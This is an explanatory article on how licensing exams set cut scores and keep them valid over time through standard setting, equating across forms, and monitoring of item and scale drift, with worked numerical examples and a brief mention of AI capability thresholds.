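# How cut scores are kept valid over time: re-setting, equating and drift in licensing exams, and the review of AI capability triggers

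## What is a cut score, and what about it can go out of date?

A cut score is the score that separates pass from fail on a test. Licensing boards use one to decide who may practice law or nursing, and professional bodies use one to decide whom to certify. Kane and Kane (2018), in *Standard Setting 101*, point out that applying a cut score takes no judgment. People exercise a good deal of judgment beforehand, when they write the test and choose the cut. A cut set too low exposes the public to incompetent practitioners, and one set too high keeps competent people out of the profession, which makes its services scarcer and more expensive.

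A licensing board can defend its cut score only for the test, job and candidates it considered when it set the score. All three change, often while the score stays the same. Licensing programs have dealt with this for decades and have routines for it. Developers of advanced AI systems now face a newer version of this problem. Their safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, and the evaluations that measure that ability can go out of date within months.

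### From a description to a number

A cut score is based on a description of what someone must be able to do to pass, which measurement specialists call the performance standard. Michael Kane, writing in The Bar Examiner (2002), explained that the cut score puts the performance standard into practice, and the standard explains what the score is supposed to mean. He gave the example of lifeguards. Most people would accept that a lifeguard must be able to swim out some distance and bring back an unconscious person, but they might disagree about how far, how fast and how heavy a person, all of which a test must specify. Kane thought a vague description was a worse problem than an imprecise number. A board that is confident of its description can tolerate some imprecision in the number, but without a clear description it has no basis for choosing even a rough one.

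In licensing and certification, the description usually portrays an imagined person who only just meets the performance standard. This person is called the minimally competent candidate, though some programs write "minimally qualified" or "borderline" instead. Babcock's *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams* outlines an example from the American Board of Radiology. This candidate practices safely and handles typical cases well, can tell that something is wrong without always knowing exactly why, and may struggle with rare presentations. The cut score should be the score this candidate would get, which is normally some way below the average because most people who seek the certificate are more competent.

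A panel of experts then turns the portrait into a score in a standard-setting study. Most of the panelists work in the occupation, and a testing specialist trains them and runs the meeting. Zieky and Perie's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* gives 10 to 15 as a suitable number of judges. The panel recommends a cut score, but the governing body responsible for the credential makes the final choice and may depart from the recommendation if it has a reason. For example, it might raise the cut if it thinks passing an incompetent pilot does far more harm than failing a competent one.

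The NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses in the United States, illustrates the steps from recommending a standard to applying it. For the latest revision, the exam's owner, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN, 2025), scheduled a panel of judges to recommend a standard for registered nurses in July 2025, its board of directors to evaluate the standard in December, and the standard to take effect on April 1, 2026. From then on, the standard applies automatically to each candidate.

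Boards choose cut scores rather than discover them, however careful they are. Zieky and Perie deny that there is a "true" cut score that a perfect panel with a perfect method would find, and they expect equally good panels to arrive at different numbers. *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs* (Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues, 2018) repeats a saying among testing specialists that standard setting is arbitrary but not capricious. Nobody can prove the judgments correct, but there are reasons behind them. A cut score can go out of date because the board's reasons for choosing it can stop applying.

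### The Angoff method

The usual way to turn the portrait into a number is the Angoff method, named after William Angoff, who wrote about it in a 1971 chapter. Fabrey and colleagues note that its variants were the most common choice for credentialing exams in 2008, and they saw little reason to think that had changed.

Each judge reads each question and estimates the chance that a minimally competent candidate would answer it correctly. On a five-question test, a judge might give estimates of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. These add up to 3.5, so the judge expects a minimally competent candidate to get 3.5 questions right, or 70 percent. The panel's recommendation is the average of all the judges' totals. If that average were also 3.5, the board would have to set the cut score at 3 or 4, a difference of 20 percentage points, because nobody can score 3.5. On a test of 200 questions, the rounding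 hardly matters.

In practice, the judges go through the questions at least twice. They first rate each question alone, then discuss the ones they disagree on most and revise their ratings if they wish. Some programs also show them how real candidates did on each question, or what share of candidates would pass at the cut they are about to recommend. Specialists disagree about how much of this information judges should see, because it can lead them to base their ratings on what candidates do know rather than what they ought to know.

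The 70 percent in the example depends on these five questions and is unrelated to a grade of C or D at school. With harder questions, the same portrait would give a lower figure.

### Forms, scales and the logit

A program cannot keep using the same questions, because candidates remember them and some retake the test, so it writes several sets of questions, called forms, to the same specification. Each form covers the same subjects in the same proportions. Test writers try to make the forms equally difficult but seldom succeed exactly, so 70 correct answers on one form may be a better performance than 70 on another. Programs therefore convert the number of correct answers to a score scale, on which a given score is meant to represent the same ability whichever form the candidate took.

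Some programs, the NCLEX among them, use a scale on which questions and candidates occupy the same line. It rests on the Rasch model, named for the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and its unit is the logit. The model gives the probability P that a candidate answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^-(ability - difficulty))

If ability and difficulty are equal, the exponent is zero and P is one half. A candidate one logit above a question has a 73 percent chance of answering it correctly, a candidate two logits above has an 88 percent chance, and a candidate one logit below has a 27 percent chance. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects P, so the position of zero on the scale is a convention.

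The model is attractive because a candidate's measured ability should not depend on which questions the candidate gets. In the words of *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, "it should not matter which selection of items we use". The data must meet this requirement, and the formula cannot guarantee that they do. If a question becomes easier for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a leak, the model's estimate of its difficulty is wrong from then on.

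A cut score can be placed on the same scale as question difficulty. NCSBN's *Number of Candidates Taking the NCLEX Examination and Percent Passing* (2025) gives the cut as 0.00 logits for registered nurses and -0.18 for practical nurses, who take a separate exam. A candidate exactly at the registered-nurse cut has an even chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0.00.

The five Angoff questions show why this is useful. Suppose the judge's estimates were right and the next form has five questions that are each half a logit harder. The formula then puts the minimally competent candidate's chances of answering them correctly at about 0.48, 0.59, 0.71, 0.38 and 0.85, which add up to roughly 3.0. The candidate's ability and the cut in logits are unchanged, but the equivalent raw score has dropped from 3.5 to 3.0. A board that left the raw cut at 3.5 would unintentionally raise its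 standard.

### Four changes under a fixed number

New questions are the routine case, and the remedy is equating, a statistical adjustment that makes scores on two forms of the same test interchangeable. In the example, equating moves the raw cut to 3.0.

Equating works only if both forms test the same thing, and occupations change. A program could equate its forms perfectly and still precisely measure nursing as nurses practiced it 15 years ago. NCSBN's *Passing Standard* defines the standard as the ability "currently required" of an entry-level nurse, and it gives changes in nursing practice as the reason the board regularly re-evaluates it. When the content has changed, the program conducts a practice analysis, a survey of what people in the occupation do. It rewrites the test specification from the results and then holds a new standard-setting study, because the old panel never judged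 the new content.

The people who take the test also change. A cut score based on what the job requires should not move because this year's candidates are weaker. The pass rate will, though, and a board can easily misread the change. In the first quarter of 2025, by NCSBN's count, 83,428 people took the registered-nurse exam and 71.6 percent passed. The rate was 46.6 percent among first-time candidates educated abroad, 51.4 percent among repeat candidates educated in the United States, and 30.2 percent among repeat candidates educated abroad. That leaves about 88 percent for first-time candidates educated in the United States. If the number of first-time candidates educated abroad doubled and every group passed at the same rate as before, the overall rate would fall to about 68 percent, even though the exam was no harder and no group was less able.

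The remedy is to monitor each group of candidates. The International Association of Forensic Nurses' *Performance standards and the standard setting process* (2021) describes an annual review in which a panel looks for changes such as a jump in retakes or a shift in candidates' education and work experience. Even with monitoring, people may still disagree about why results changed. Becker's *NCLEX pass rates dip in 2025* reports that the annual NCLEX pass rate for registered nurses rose from 63.4 percent in 2022 to 73.3 percent in 2024, then fell to 69.1 percent in 2025. NCSBN had redesigned the exam in 2023 but kept the passing standard. Critics took the initial rise as a sign that the test had become easier, while nurse educators credited better teaching and preparation.

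A change in who takes the exam can also make the cut score itself less valid, and pass rates will not show this. According to Fabrey and colleagues, panels often base their description of the minimally competent candidate on the eligibility rules, such as a particular degree and three years of experience. They then set the cut score assuming that candidates have learned things from that training that the exam does not test. If the program relaxes its rules, a candidate with the same score may lack that training.

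Lastly, society's view of what is good enough can change even when the test, the job and the candidates stay the same. In an example Kane gives, the US National Institutes of Health in June 1998 lowered the body mass index at which an adult counts as overweight from 28 to 25, or from about 170 pounds to about 155 for someone five feet six inches tall. This reclassified 29 million Americans as overweight, though they had gained no weight. Evidence linking weight to illness had persuaded a committee that the old line was too lenient. This was a policy decision, which no statistical adjustment could have produced or prevented. The same is true when a licensing board comes to expect more, or less, of new entrants.

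Expectations can also change without a committee deciding to change them. Judges' ideas of what people should be able to do depend on what they believe people can do. Zieky and Perie remark that nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes to count as proficient in physical education. If ordinary performance rises or falls over the years, a panel's sense of "adequate" may well change with it.

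### Carrying over and re-justification

Equating is a form of carrying over: it keeps the same standard on a new test without reconsidering where that standard should lie. Re-justification happens when the board conducts a new practice analysis and panel, or makes a new policy decision, and argues again, with new evidence, that the standard and its cut score are in the right place.

It is hard to tell from the number alone whether a cut score has been carried over or re-justified. In the example, carrying over moved the raw cut from 3.5 to 3.0 but did not change the standard. Re-justification can leave the number unchanged. In December 2022, NCSBN (2022) announced that its board had voted to uphold the existing passing standards for the redesigned NCLEX. The board had new evidence from 2022 for this decision. It had convened expert panels, which went through a standard-setting procedure and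 supported keeping the standard, and it had looked at national surveys of nursing professionals.

Programs get into trouble when they use standard setting to do the job of equating, or the reverse. Fabrey and colleagues describe holding a new standard-setting study for every form as a potential misuse of the method, which was not designed to keep a standard constant. Two panels seldom agree exactly, so the standard shifts a little each time, and whether a borderline candidate passes depends partly on which panel rated that form. The opposite mistake, relying on equating alone, is harder to notice. A program can correctly equate each form to the one before it for 20 years and still be applying a panel's judgment about a job that has since changed. In Kane's account, validating a pass/fail decision requires showing both that the cut score reflects the performance standard and that the standard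 is reasonable for the decision. Good equating helps keep the cut score tied to the standard, but the board has to make the case again that the standard is reasonable.

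## How is a passing score carried over to a new form of the test?

Suppose a certification board sets its cut score at 70 out of 100 and writes a new form for the next year. Keeping the cut at 70 would raise the standard if the new form were harder and lower it if the form were easier. To carry the cut over, the board has to find the score on the new form that requires the same ability as 70 did on the old one.

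Average scores alone don't show whether a new form is easier or harder than the old one, because they depend on the people as well as the questions. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, gives the example of a 40-question test whose average rises from 27 one year to 30 the next. The second form may have been easier, the second group may have been better, or both may be true.

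A board might instead adjust the scores so that every group has the same average. Kolen imagines an exam held in February and August, with scores adjusted to average 50 on each date. If the August candidates tend to be stronger, a candidate would do better to take the exam in February, when the same performance earns a higher score. The adjustment also hides any real change in the candidates' ability, since the average is always 50. Passing a fixed share of candidates each time has the same flaw.

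A testing program therefore has to separate the difficulty of the form from the ability of the group taking it, which it does by arranging who answers which questions.

### Three ways to collect the data

The most direct method, called the single-group design, is to give both forms to the same people. In one of Kolen's examples, a group averages 72 on one 100-question form and 77 on another. Because the same people took both, the second form must be about five points easier. Tiredness and practice can distort the comparison, so half the group should take the forms in the opposite order. The design also doubles the testing time, which few license candidates would accept, though an AI model could take both forms.

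In the random-groups design, each candidate takes one form, and the program hands out the old and new forms alternately. With enough candidates, the two groups will be about equally able, so any difference between their average scores comes from the forms. According to *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), the ACT and the SAT, the two main college admissions tests in the United States, both use this design, although the SAT relied on anchors before its 2016 redesign. The design needs larger samples than the single-group design, and the program has to use the old form again, which is risky if candidates have shared its questions.

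A program that can give only one form on each date uses an anchor, a set of questions that appears on both forms. A different group takes each form, so the program uses scores on the anchor to estimate how much the groups differ in ability. It attributes the rest of the difference in scores to the forms. Textbooks call this design NEAT, for "nonequivalent groups with anchor test."

Kolen uses the averages of 72 and 77 again to show how an anchor can change the conclusion. Group A averages 72 on Form 1, and a different Group B averages 77 on Form 2. On the 20 questions the forms share, Group A averages 13 right and Group B averages 15, so Group B is 10 percentage points ahead on those questions but only 5 points ahead on the whole test. If the 10-point lead held across a full form, Form 2 would be about 5 points harder than Form 1, even though its average was higher. Kolen warns that this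 reasoning is oversimplified. If a proper statistical method put Group B only 4 points ahead on a full form, Form 2 would be one point easier. The conclusion depends on how the program uses the gap on the 20 shared questions to estimate the gap on a full 100-question form.

It also depends on which questions are in the anchor. In another of Kolen's examples, a test has equal numbers of two types of question. Group A gets 70 percent of the first type right and 80 percent of the second, while Group B does the reverse, so both groups average 75 percent on the whole test. If three-quarters of the anchor questions are of the first type, Group A will average 72.5 percent on the anchor and Group B 77.5 percent. The program would wrongly conclude that Group B was more able and had taken a harder form, and would lower the cut on that form. The anchor should therefore be a miniature version of the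 whole test. Each anchor question should also be in roughly the same position on both forms, because position can affect how hard a question is.

Moses gives the usual minimum length for an anchor as 20 questions or 20 percent of the test. The anchor can count toward the candidate's score or be in a separate, unscored section. With a separate section, the program can publish every scored question afterward, as some US states require for certain tests. But candidates who guess which section is unscored may not try as hard on it, which would bias the equating. In either case, the anchor questions must be as hard for the second group as they were for the first, so the program has to find and drop any that have leaked or gone out of date.

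### Turning the data into a conversion

Mean equating is the simplest method. If one group averages 72 on Form 1 and 77 on Form 2, the program subtracts 5 from every Form 2 score, so a 70 on Form 2 counts as a 65 on Form 1.

Forms can also differ in how widely they spread candidates out, which the standard deviation measures. Linear equating treats two scores as equivalent if they are the same number of standard deviations from their averages. In Kolen's example, the standard deviations are 9 on Form 1 and 10 on Form 2, which gives:

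Form 1 score = 0.9 × Form 2 score + 2.7

A 67 on Form 2 becomes 63, and an 87 becomes 81. Form 2 is therefore four points easier for weaker candidates and six points easier for stronger ones. Mean equating would miss this difference.

Equipercentile equating matches scores with the same percentile rank, meaning the same share of the group scored below them. Kolen applied it to two 40-question forms of the ACT mathematics test, using data from more than 3,000 students. A score of 20 on one form matched about 17 on the other, and 25 matched about 23. Because this method follows the data most closely, it also picks up chance irregularities, so programs usually smooth the curve. It needs larger samples than the other two methods. If the two forms have score distributions of the same shape, it gives the same result as linear equating.

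If a program carried its cut over by predicting candidates' scores on one form from their scores on the other, the cut would move closer to the average with each new form, because predicted scores tend toward the average. Suppose two forms both have an average of 72 and a standard deviation of 10, and scores on them correlate at 0.8. The best prediction for someone who scored 62 on the new form is 64 on the old one. In the other direction, the best prediction for someone who scored 64 on the old form is 65.6 on the new one.

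For this reason, Moses's requirements for equating include that the conversion give the same pairs of scores in both directions. The forms must also test the same thing under the same conditions and have equally high reliability, meaning that chance has the same small effect on scores from both. Candidates of any ability should have no reason to prefer one form, and the conversion should be the same whichever group the program uses to work it out. Moses regards these as ideals that real programs only approach.

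### A worked example

To illustrate the chained linear method, suppose each form has 100 questions, including 20 anchor questions that count toward the score, and the cut on the old form is 70.

| | New form | Old form |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 72 | 74 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 10 |
| Average anchor score | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Standard deviation of anchor scores | 3 | 3 |

The method makes two linear conversions, one after the other. Brennan (2006), in *Chained Linear Equating*, sets out the algebra, and his textbook with Kolen, *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking*, covers the related formulas. The people who took the new form provide the first conversion, from a new-form score x to an anchor score a:

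a = 14.5 + (3/10) × (x - 72)

The people who took the old form provide the second, from an anchor score to an old-form score y:

y = 74 + (10/3) × (a - 14.0)

Putting the first into the second gives:

y = 74 + 1.67 + (x - 72) = x + 3.67

The new group averaged half a question more than the old group on the anchor, which is one-sixth of a standard deviation. If the new group had taken the old form, it would presumably have beaten the old group by one-sixth of a standard deviation there too, or 1.67 points, and averaged 75.67. It averaged 72 on the new form, so the new form is 3.67 points harder, and the old cut of 70 becomes 66.33.

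A board that looked only at the averages would have found the new form 2 points harder and set the cut at 68, which is too high because the new group's greater ability hid some of the extra difficulty. Keeping the cut at 70 would be further off. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 11 percent of the new group would score 67, 68 or 69, and all of them would fail even though they did better than a candidate who scored 70 on the old form.

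Since nobody can score 66.33, the board also needs a rounding rule, and it should choose one before it sees the results. A score of 66 on the new form is equivalent to 69.67 on the old one, just short of the cut, and a score of 67 is equivalent to 70.67. About 3 percent of the group would score exactly 66, and whether they pass depends on the rule. Rounding can cause trouble again when a program reports scores on a separate scale. Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* gives an example in which two raw scores on one form both convert to 199 and none converts to 200. If the cut were 200, candidates who took that form would in effect need 201.

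The chained method assumes that each of the two conversions would be the same in the other group. Other methods make different assumptions about how far a gap on the anchor carries over to the whole test. The Tucker method uses the correlation between anchor and total scores. If that correlation is 0.8, the method credits the new group with 1.33 extra points and puts the cut at 66.67. The Levine method assumes that the anchor and the test measure exactly the same ability apart from chance error. That error makes the anchor gap look smaller than it is, so the method enlarges the gap to 2.08 points and puts the cut at 65.92. Brennan shows that, when the anchor counts toward the score, the chained method scales up the anchor gap more than the Tucker method and less than the Levine method, so on average its results should fall between theirs.

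The three methods agree when the groups have the same anchor scores, and the choice of method matters more as the groups differ more. In the research Moses summarizes, Tucker-type methods had less overall error when the groups were similar, and chained methods were less biased when the groups differed. Puhan (2010), in *Chained Versus Post-Stratification Equating in a Linear Context*, recommends the chained linear or Levine method when the groups differ in ability or the anchor does not correlate very highly with the test.

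### Keeping the cut in logits

A program that uses the Rasch model, the simplest item response theory model, can keep the cut at the same point on the logit scale and place the new questions on that scale. Equating with item response theory models takes three steps, according to *Module 10 Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025): choosing a design, putting the difficulty estimates on a common scale, and converting the scores.

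The middle step is necessary because the zero on a logit scale is only a convention. An analyst who works on a new form by itself might put zero at the average difficulty of that form's questions. Suppose the anchor questions average 0.10 logits on the program's existing scale and -0.15 in the new analysis. They are the same questions, so the difference of 0.25 comes only from where each analysis put its zero. Adding 0.25 to every difficulty estimate from the new analysis puts the new questions on the old scale. The analyst then calculates the raw cut as in the five-question example, by adding up the chances that a candidate exactly at the cut would answer each new question correctly.

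*Assessing professional competence in optometry* describes how an optometry exam in Australia and New Zealand carries its passing score over to a new form. Successive forms share 20 of their 120 scored questions. The analysts put the shared questions from both forms on one scale and test whether each has kept its difficulty. They drop any question that falls outside a 95 percent confidence band and hold the others at their previous difficulty values. They then set the cut score so that passing takes the same ability as before.

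A further advantage is that a program can build a form entirely from questions whose difficulty it already knows, so the cut is ready before anyone takes the form. This is called pre-equating. Adaptive tests, which choose each candidate's questions during the exam, depend on it. Moses is wary of it for ordinary forms, since a question may be harder or easier in a new position or next to different questions. He suggests it mainly for programs that must have the conversion in advance.

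These models also assume that the test measures a single ability, or something close to it, and professional exams often cover several subjects. This may be less of a problem than it sounds. In *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, Benton and Carroll (2025) compared 69 equating methods on data from 1,000 real exams, most of them school exams, and found that methods based on item response theory performed well even when the models fitted the data worse than the usual guidelines allow.

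### Programs with few candidates

Many certification programs test only a few dozen people on each form, so the average scores are unreliable. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, the average of 25 candidates is uncertain by about 2 points, more than half the adjustment in the worked example. Small programs therefore use methods that make stronger assumptions so that they have less to estimate from the data.

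Identity equating keeps the same raw cut score on the new form, with no adjustment. Moses describes its use with the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for US recruits in the First World War. The test's developers assigned questions to forms at random, checked how difficult the forms were, and treated scores on the forms they kept as interchangeable. This is reasonable if the forms are very similar, but otherwise the cut will be wrong by the full difference in difficulty. Kim, von Davier and Haberman found substantial bias from identity equating when forms differed markedly in difficulty, according to the abstract of their 2011 paper in *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), a list from the National Council on Measurement in Education. They also tried a compromise, called a synthetic function, that averages the identity result with an estimated one. How well it worked depended on how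 similar the forms were.

Nominal weights mean equating multiplies the gap between the two groups' average anchor scores by the ratio of test length to anchor length. If the test is five times as long as the anchor, a gap of half a question becomes 2.5 points. Kolen called this reasoning oversimplified. Its simplicity helps small programs, though, because the method uses only averages and needs no estimates of spread or correlation, which are especially unreliable with few candidates. In the worked example, it estimates that the new form is 4.5 points harder and puts the cut at 65.5.

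Circle-arc equating fixes the two ends of the scale by assumption. In the version Benton and Carroll describe, zero on one form matches zero on the other, and full marks match full marks. Only one point in the middle, usually the average, comes from the data, and the method draws an arc of a circle through all three. The adjustment is therefore largest for middle scores and falls to zero at the ends. This makes sense because a candidate who knows nothing, or everything, will do equally well on an easy or a hard form. With the middle point taken from the chained calculation, the new cut is about 65.9.

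The table below compares the results of each method on the same data. The Tucker and Levine figures assume the correlation of 0.8.

| Method | What the program estimates from the data | New cut | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing | 70 | 70 |
| Comparing averages, no anchor | Average scores | 68 | 68 |
| Tucker | Averages, spreads, correlations | 66.7 | 67 |
| Chained linear | Averages, spreads | 66.3 | 67 |
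| Levine | Averages, spreads, correlations | 65.9 | 66 |
| Circle-arc | One middle point | 65.9 | 66 |
| Nominal weights mean | Averages | 65.5 | 66 |

The methods that use the anchor differ by one raw point after rounding. Not adjusting makes a difference of three or four points. These results hold only for the invented figures used here, and a larger gap between the groups would separate the methods further.

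Studies of real data also favor equating over doing nothing. In *Equating in small-scale language testing programs*, researchers at a university's English program compared seven equating methods with no equating on two forms, one taken by 173 people and the other by 88. *Equating at a Small Language Program* reports that error was highest with no equating and with mean equating, and lowest with a version of the circle-arc method. Equating also reduced the risk of passing people who should have failed.

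Benton and Carroll's study was much larger. They split each of their 1,000 exams into two forms with some questions in common, drew samples of 50 to 2,000 candidates per form, and varied the length of the anchor and the gap in ability between the groups. Every exam had at least 5,000 candidates, so they could calculate the correct conversion from the full data and measure each method's error against it. With samples of 100 or fewer, the best methods were a Rasch method and their own new method, odds-transform equating, which fixes the same three points as circle-arc but needs only one formula. Another method beat identity equating consistently enough that they advise against identity equating in most cases.

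This result probably exaggerates how poorly identity equating works for a careful program. Benton and Carroll assigned questions to forms at random, and in extreme cases the two forms differed by seven to nine marks, although a typical form had fewer than 40. A test developer who matches the forms question by question should do better than chance. But small programs often have little information about how hard their new questions are, which makes matching difficult.

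### Why not convene a new panel for each form?

A small program might prefer to avoid the statistics and have a panel rate every new form, though Fabrey and colleagues warn against using standard setting this way. This has the same problem as comparing averages. If one panel recommends 70 and a new panel recommends 66 for the next form, the new form may be harder, the new panel may be more lenient, or both. The board cannot tell which, so adopting 66 may lower its standard by accident.

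In principle, a panel of judges could carry a passing score over to a new form. Bramley and Benton (2017), in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgment for linking cut-scores on two tests*, point out that setting a standard on two tests is conceptually close to equating them with item response theory. In both cases, the aim is to find the scores on the two tests that correspond to the same ability. A panel with a perfectly stable idea of the minimally competent candidate, and a perfect sense of how hard each question is, would set the same cut as equating. In practice, *Using Judgmental Estimates of Item Difficulty to Assemble Test Forms*, a study from the Educational Testing Service, found that cuts from judgments of difficulty differed from equated cuts by one or two raw points.

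*Maintaining Equivalent Cut Scores for Small Sample Test Forms* (Dwyer, 2016) gives the most direct comparison of equating and panel ratings. Dwyer started with one form of a large national certification test, which 4,397 people had taken and 13 panelists had rated. He split it into smaller forms with matching content and some questions in common, then repeatedly drew small samples to see how much error each approach would introduce into the cut score on a new form. For equating, he tested the circle-arc and nominal weights mean methods with samples of 10, 25, 50 and 100 candidates. For the panels, he drew groups of 8 from the real panelists and simulated groups of 8, 13 and 20.

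Dwyer tried two ways of using panels. Resetting takes the new panel's recommendation as the standard. Rescaling applies the idea of an anchor to the judges. Both panels rate the common questions, and the program treats any consistent difference in those ratings as a difference in how strict the panels are. He could not establish which method worked better, but small-sample equating consistently gave cuts with less bias and less random error than either. Fabrey and colleagues summarize the result as showing that equating with as few as 25 candidates held the standard better than a new standard-setting study did.

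The study used a single test and a single panel, so the exact figure of 25 may not apply elsewhere. Conditions also favored equating, because the forms came from one exam and no anchor question had time to leak or go out of date. Panels probably had an advantage too, since the resampled groups all came from the same 13 people, who presumably had the same training and discussion. Panels that meet years apart would probably differ more.

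Equating requires candidates' answers, but a program may need a cut score before anyone has taken the new form. It may also have so few candidates, or such unusual ones, that the estimates are useless. In these cases, Fabrey and colleagues suggest identity equating, or changing the standard-setting procedure to make it more likely to hold everyone to the same standard. Dwyer's rescaling is one such change, though his results give no firm reason to expect it to help.

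### How error builds up over many forms

Programs usually equate each new form to the previous one rather than to the original, so after some years the cut score depends on a long chain of conversions. Each conversion adds some error, and the two kinds of error grow at different rates.

Random error comes from which people happened to take each form. It raises the score at some links and lowers it at others, so it partly cancels out. If the errors at each link are independent and equally large, the total grows with the square root of the number of links. Bias pushes the score in the same direction at every link, so it grows in proportion to the number of links. The following table assumes a random error of 0.5 points and a bias of 0.2 points at each link.

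| Links in the chain | Random error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The bias starts out smaller than the random error but exceeds it after about six links. It could easily go unnoticed at any single link. Suppose candidates share some anchor questions, so that each new group does slightly better on them than its ability warrants. The program will overestimate each group's ability and each new form's difficulty, and will lower the cut every time. With the figures in the worked example, a rise of 0.06 of a question in the average anchor score would produce a bias of 0.2 points.

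Guo (2010) warns in *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings* that after many equatings the accumulated error can be too large to ignore, even compared with the standard error of measurement, which is how much one person's score would vary by chance over repeated tests. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, the standard error of measurement is about 3 points, and the table shows 2 points of random equating error after 16 links. Equating error moves everyone who took the form in the same direction, whereas measurement error helps some candidates and hurts others. In the worked example, a cut that was 2 points too high would wrongly fail about 7 percent of the group.

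Guo derived a formula that updates the accumulated random error after each new equating. It needs only summary statistics from past exams, so a testing program can apply it without going back to individual answers. The formula does not cover systematic error, or bias, which Kolen notes is much harder to estimate than random error because it comes from assumptions that failed without anyone noticing.

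One way to detect bias is to test a method where the right answer is known. Gafni and Melamed, in *Using the Circular Equating Paradigm for Comparison of Linear Equating Models*, equated a test to itself through chains of different lengths. A perfect method would return every score unchanged, so any difference between the starting and final scores is error. But the check can miss bias, because identity equating, which leaves scores unadjusted, would pass it perfectly however much the forms in between differed.

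Programs can also slow the buildup of error by linking each new form to more than one old form. If two links are independent and each has a random error of 0.5 points, their average has an error of about 0.35. A large disagreement between the links also indicates a problem with at least one of them. *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, a study of 44 administrations of the SAT, found that conversions based on a single link drifted further than those based on several.

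A program could even avoid a chain by linking every form directly to the first one, but it would have to reuse the same questions indefinitely, and candidates would eventually learn them. Wiberg argues in *Linkage plans with IRT observed-score equating* that the choice of which forms to link affects how stable and fair the scores are, and should be planned as carefully as the equating itself. More links reduce accumulated error, but they also increase the share of each form's questions that some candidates may have seen.

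## How does a program notice that its standard has drifted?

Equating depends on assumptions that can fail unnoticed, so programs also look for drift, an unintended change over time in what a question, scale or cut score means.

A question drifts when its difficulty changes relative to the other questions, for example because candidates shared it online, the practice it covers went out of date, or schools started teaching the topic to everyone. A scale drifts when the same score comes to represent more or less ability than before, often because small errors have built up along a chain of conversions. The meaning of a cut score drifts when the score still represents the same ability, but that ability is no longer what the job requires. One kind of drift can occur without the others. A leaked question does not harm the scale if the program removes it from the anchor in time, and a cut score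 can become obsolete while the scale stays stable.

### Checking the anchor questions one by one

When a program reuses anchor questions, it holds them at their old difficulties so that the new questions fall on the old scale. It can also estimate each anchor question's difficulty from the new answers alone. The new estimate minus the old difficulty is the question's displacement. A question that goes from 0.40 logits to -0.20 has a displacement of -0.60, which means it has become easier. *How much item drift is too much?* (O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues, 2013) explains that programs commonly stop using a question as an anchor if its displacement is too large, and give it the new difficulty instead.

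There is no agreed threshold for how far an anchor question's difficulty can shift before it should be flagged. One early recommendation was 0.5 logits, because difficulties usually run from -2.5 to 2.5, so 0.5 is a tenth of the range. The American Board of Family Medicine and the American Board of Pediatrics both use 0.6. With that threshold, the family medicine board typically flags 10 to 25 percent of its anchor questions. The pediatrics board flags 5 to 15 percent on its largest exams and 10 to 30 percent on its subspecialty exams, which have far fewer candidates.

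Chance probably explains much of the higher rate on small exams. *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* (Stahl and Muckle, 2007) reports simulations in which the standard error of a question's difficulty was about 0.17 logits with 200 candidates. With 30 candidates it would be about 0.44, and roughly one stable question in six would appear to drift by more than 0.6 logits by chance.

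The board that certifies nurse anesthetists in the United States therefore counts a question as drifted only if its displacement is at least 0.75 logits and more than twice its standard error. In Rasch Measurement Transactions (2025), Chadha, Deutz and Muckle describe how they applied this rule when the board replaced a single exam with short quarterly sets of questions. About 35 of 782 questions (4.5 percent) had drifted, and nearly two-thirds of those had become harder. The board sees at least as much drift over six months of ordinary use.

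A program can't tell from the numbers why a question changed, but the reason affects what the program should do. O'Neill and colleagues imagine a question about HIV that appears on an exam in 1986 and again in 1992. In 1986 it tests obscure immunology, but by 1992 anyone who follows the news might know the answer. Keeping the old difficulty rating would then give candidates too much credit. But if a program stops holding the ratings of too many anchor questions fixed, it loses control over what the scale measures.

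Leaks are harder to detect than changes in teaching because they reach only some of the candidates. Smith (2014), in *The Susceptibility of Performance Items to Exposure*, reports that whole banks of questions from information technology certification exams are often online within days of publication. Han and Guo (2011), in *Potential Impact of Item Parameter Drift Due to Practice and Curriculum Change*, criticize most simulations of drift for assuming that a question becomes easier for everyone. Suppose half the candidates would normally answer a question correctly. If 20 percent of all candidates have seen the answer, the share who get it right rises to 60 percent, which is a displacement of about -0.4 logits. The leak has to reach about 30 percent of candidates before the displacement passes the 0.6 line.

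Programs that run adaptive tests check each batch of questions after use. According to *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations*, if a question's difficulty shifts moderately in the same direction in two successive batches, the program resets it to the average of the two new values. If the shift is large, the program withdraws the question immediately.

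### The robust z statistic

A fixed threshold takes no account of how much the other anchor questions moved. The robust z statistic does. Huynh and Meyer (2010), in *Use of Robust z in Detecting Unstable Items in Item Response Theory Models*, define it as:

z = (d - median) / (0.74 × interquartile range)

Here d is the change in a question's difficulty, and the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the changes. Multiplying that range by 0.74 gives the standard deviation if the changes follow a bell curve. Programs commonly flag a question if its z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

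Suppose eight anchor questions change by -0.85, -0.10, -0.06, -0.04, 0.00, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 logits. The median change is -0.02. The lower and upper quartiles are -0.08 and 0.035, so the interquartile range is 0.115 and the denominator of the robust z is 0.085. The table compares the robust z with an ordinary z, which uses the mean and standard deviation.

| Change in difficulty | Robust z | Ordinary z | Change minus the average change |
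|---|---|---|---|
| -0.85 | -9.8 | -2.4 | -0.74 |
| -0.10 | -0.9 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| -0.06 | -0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| -0.04 | -0.2 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
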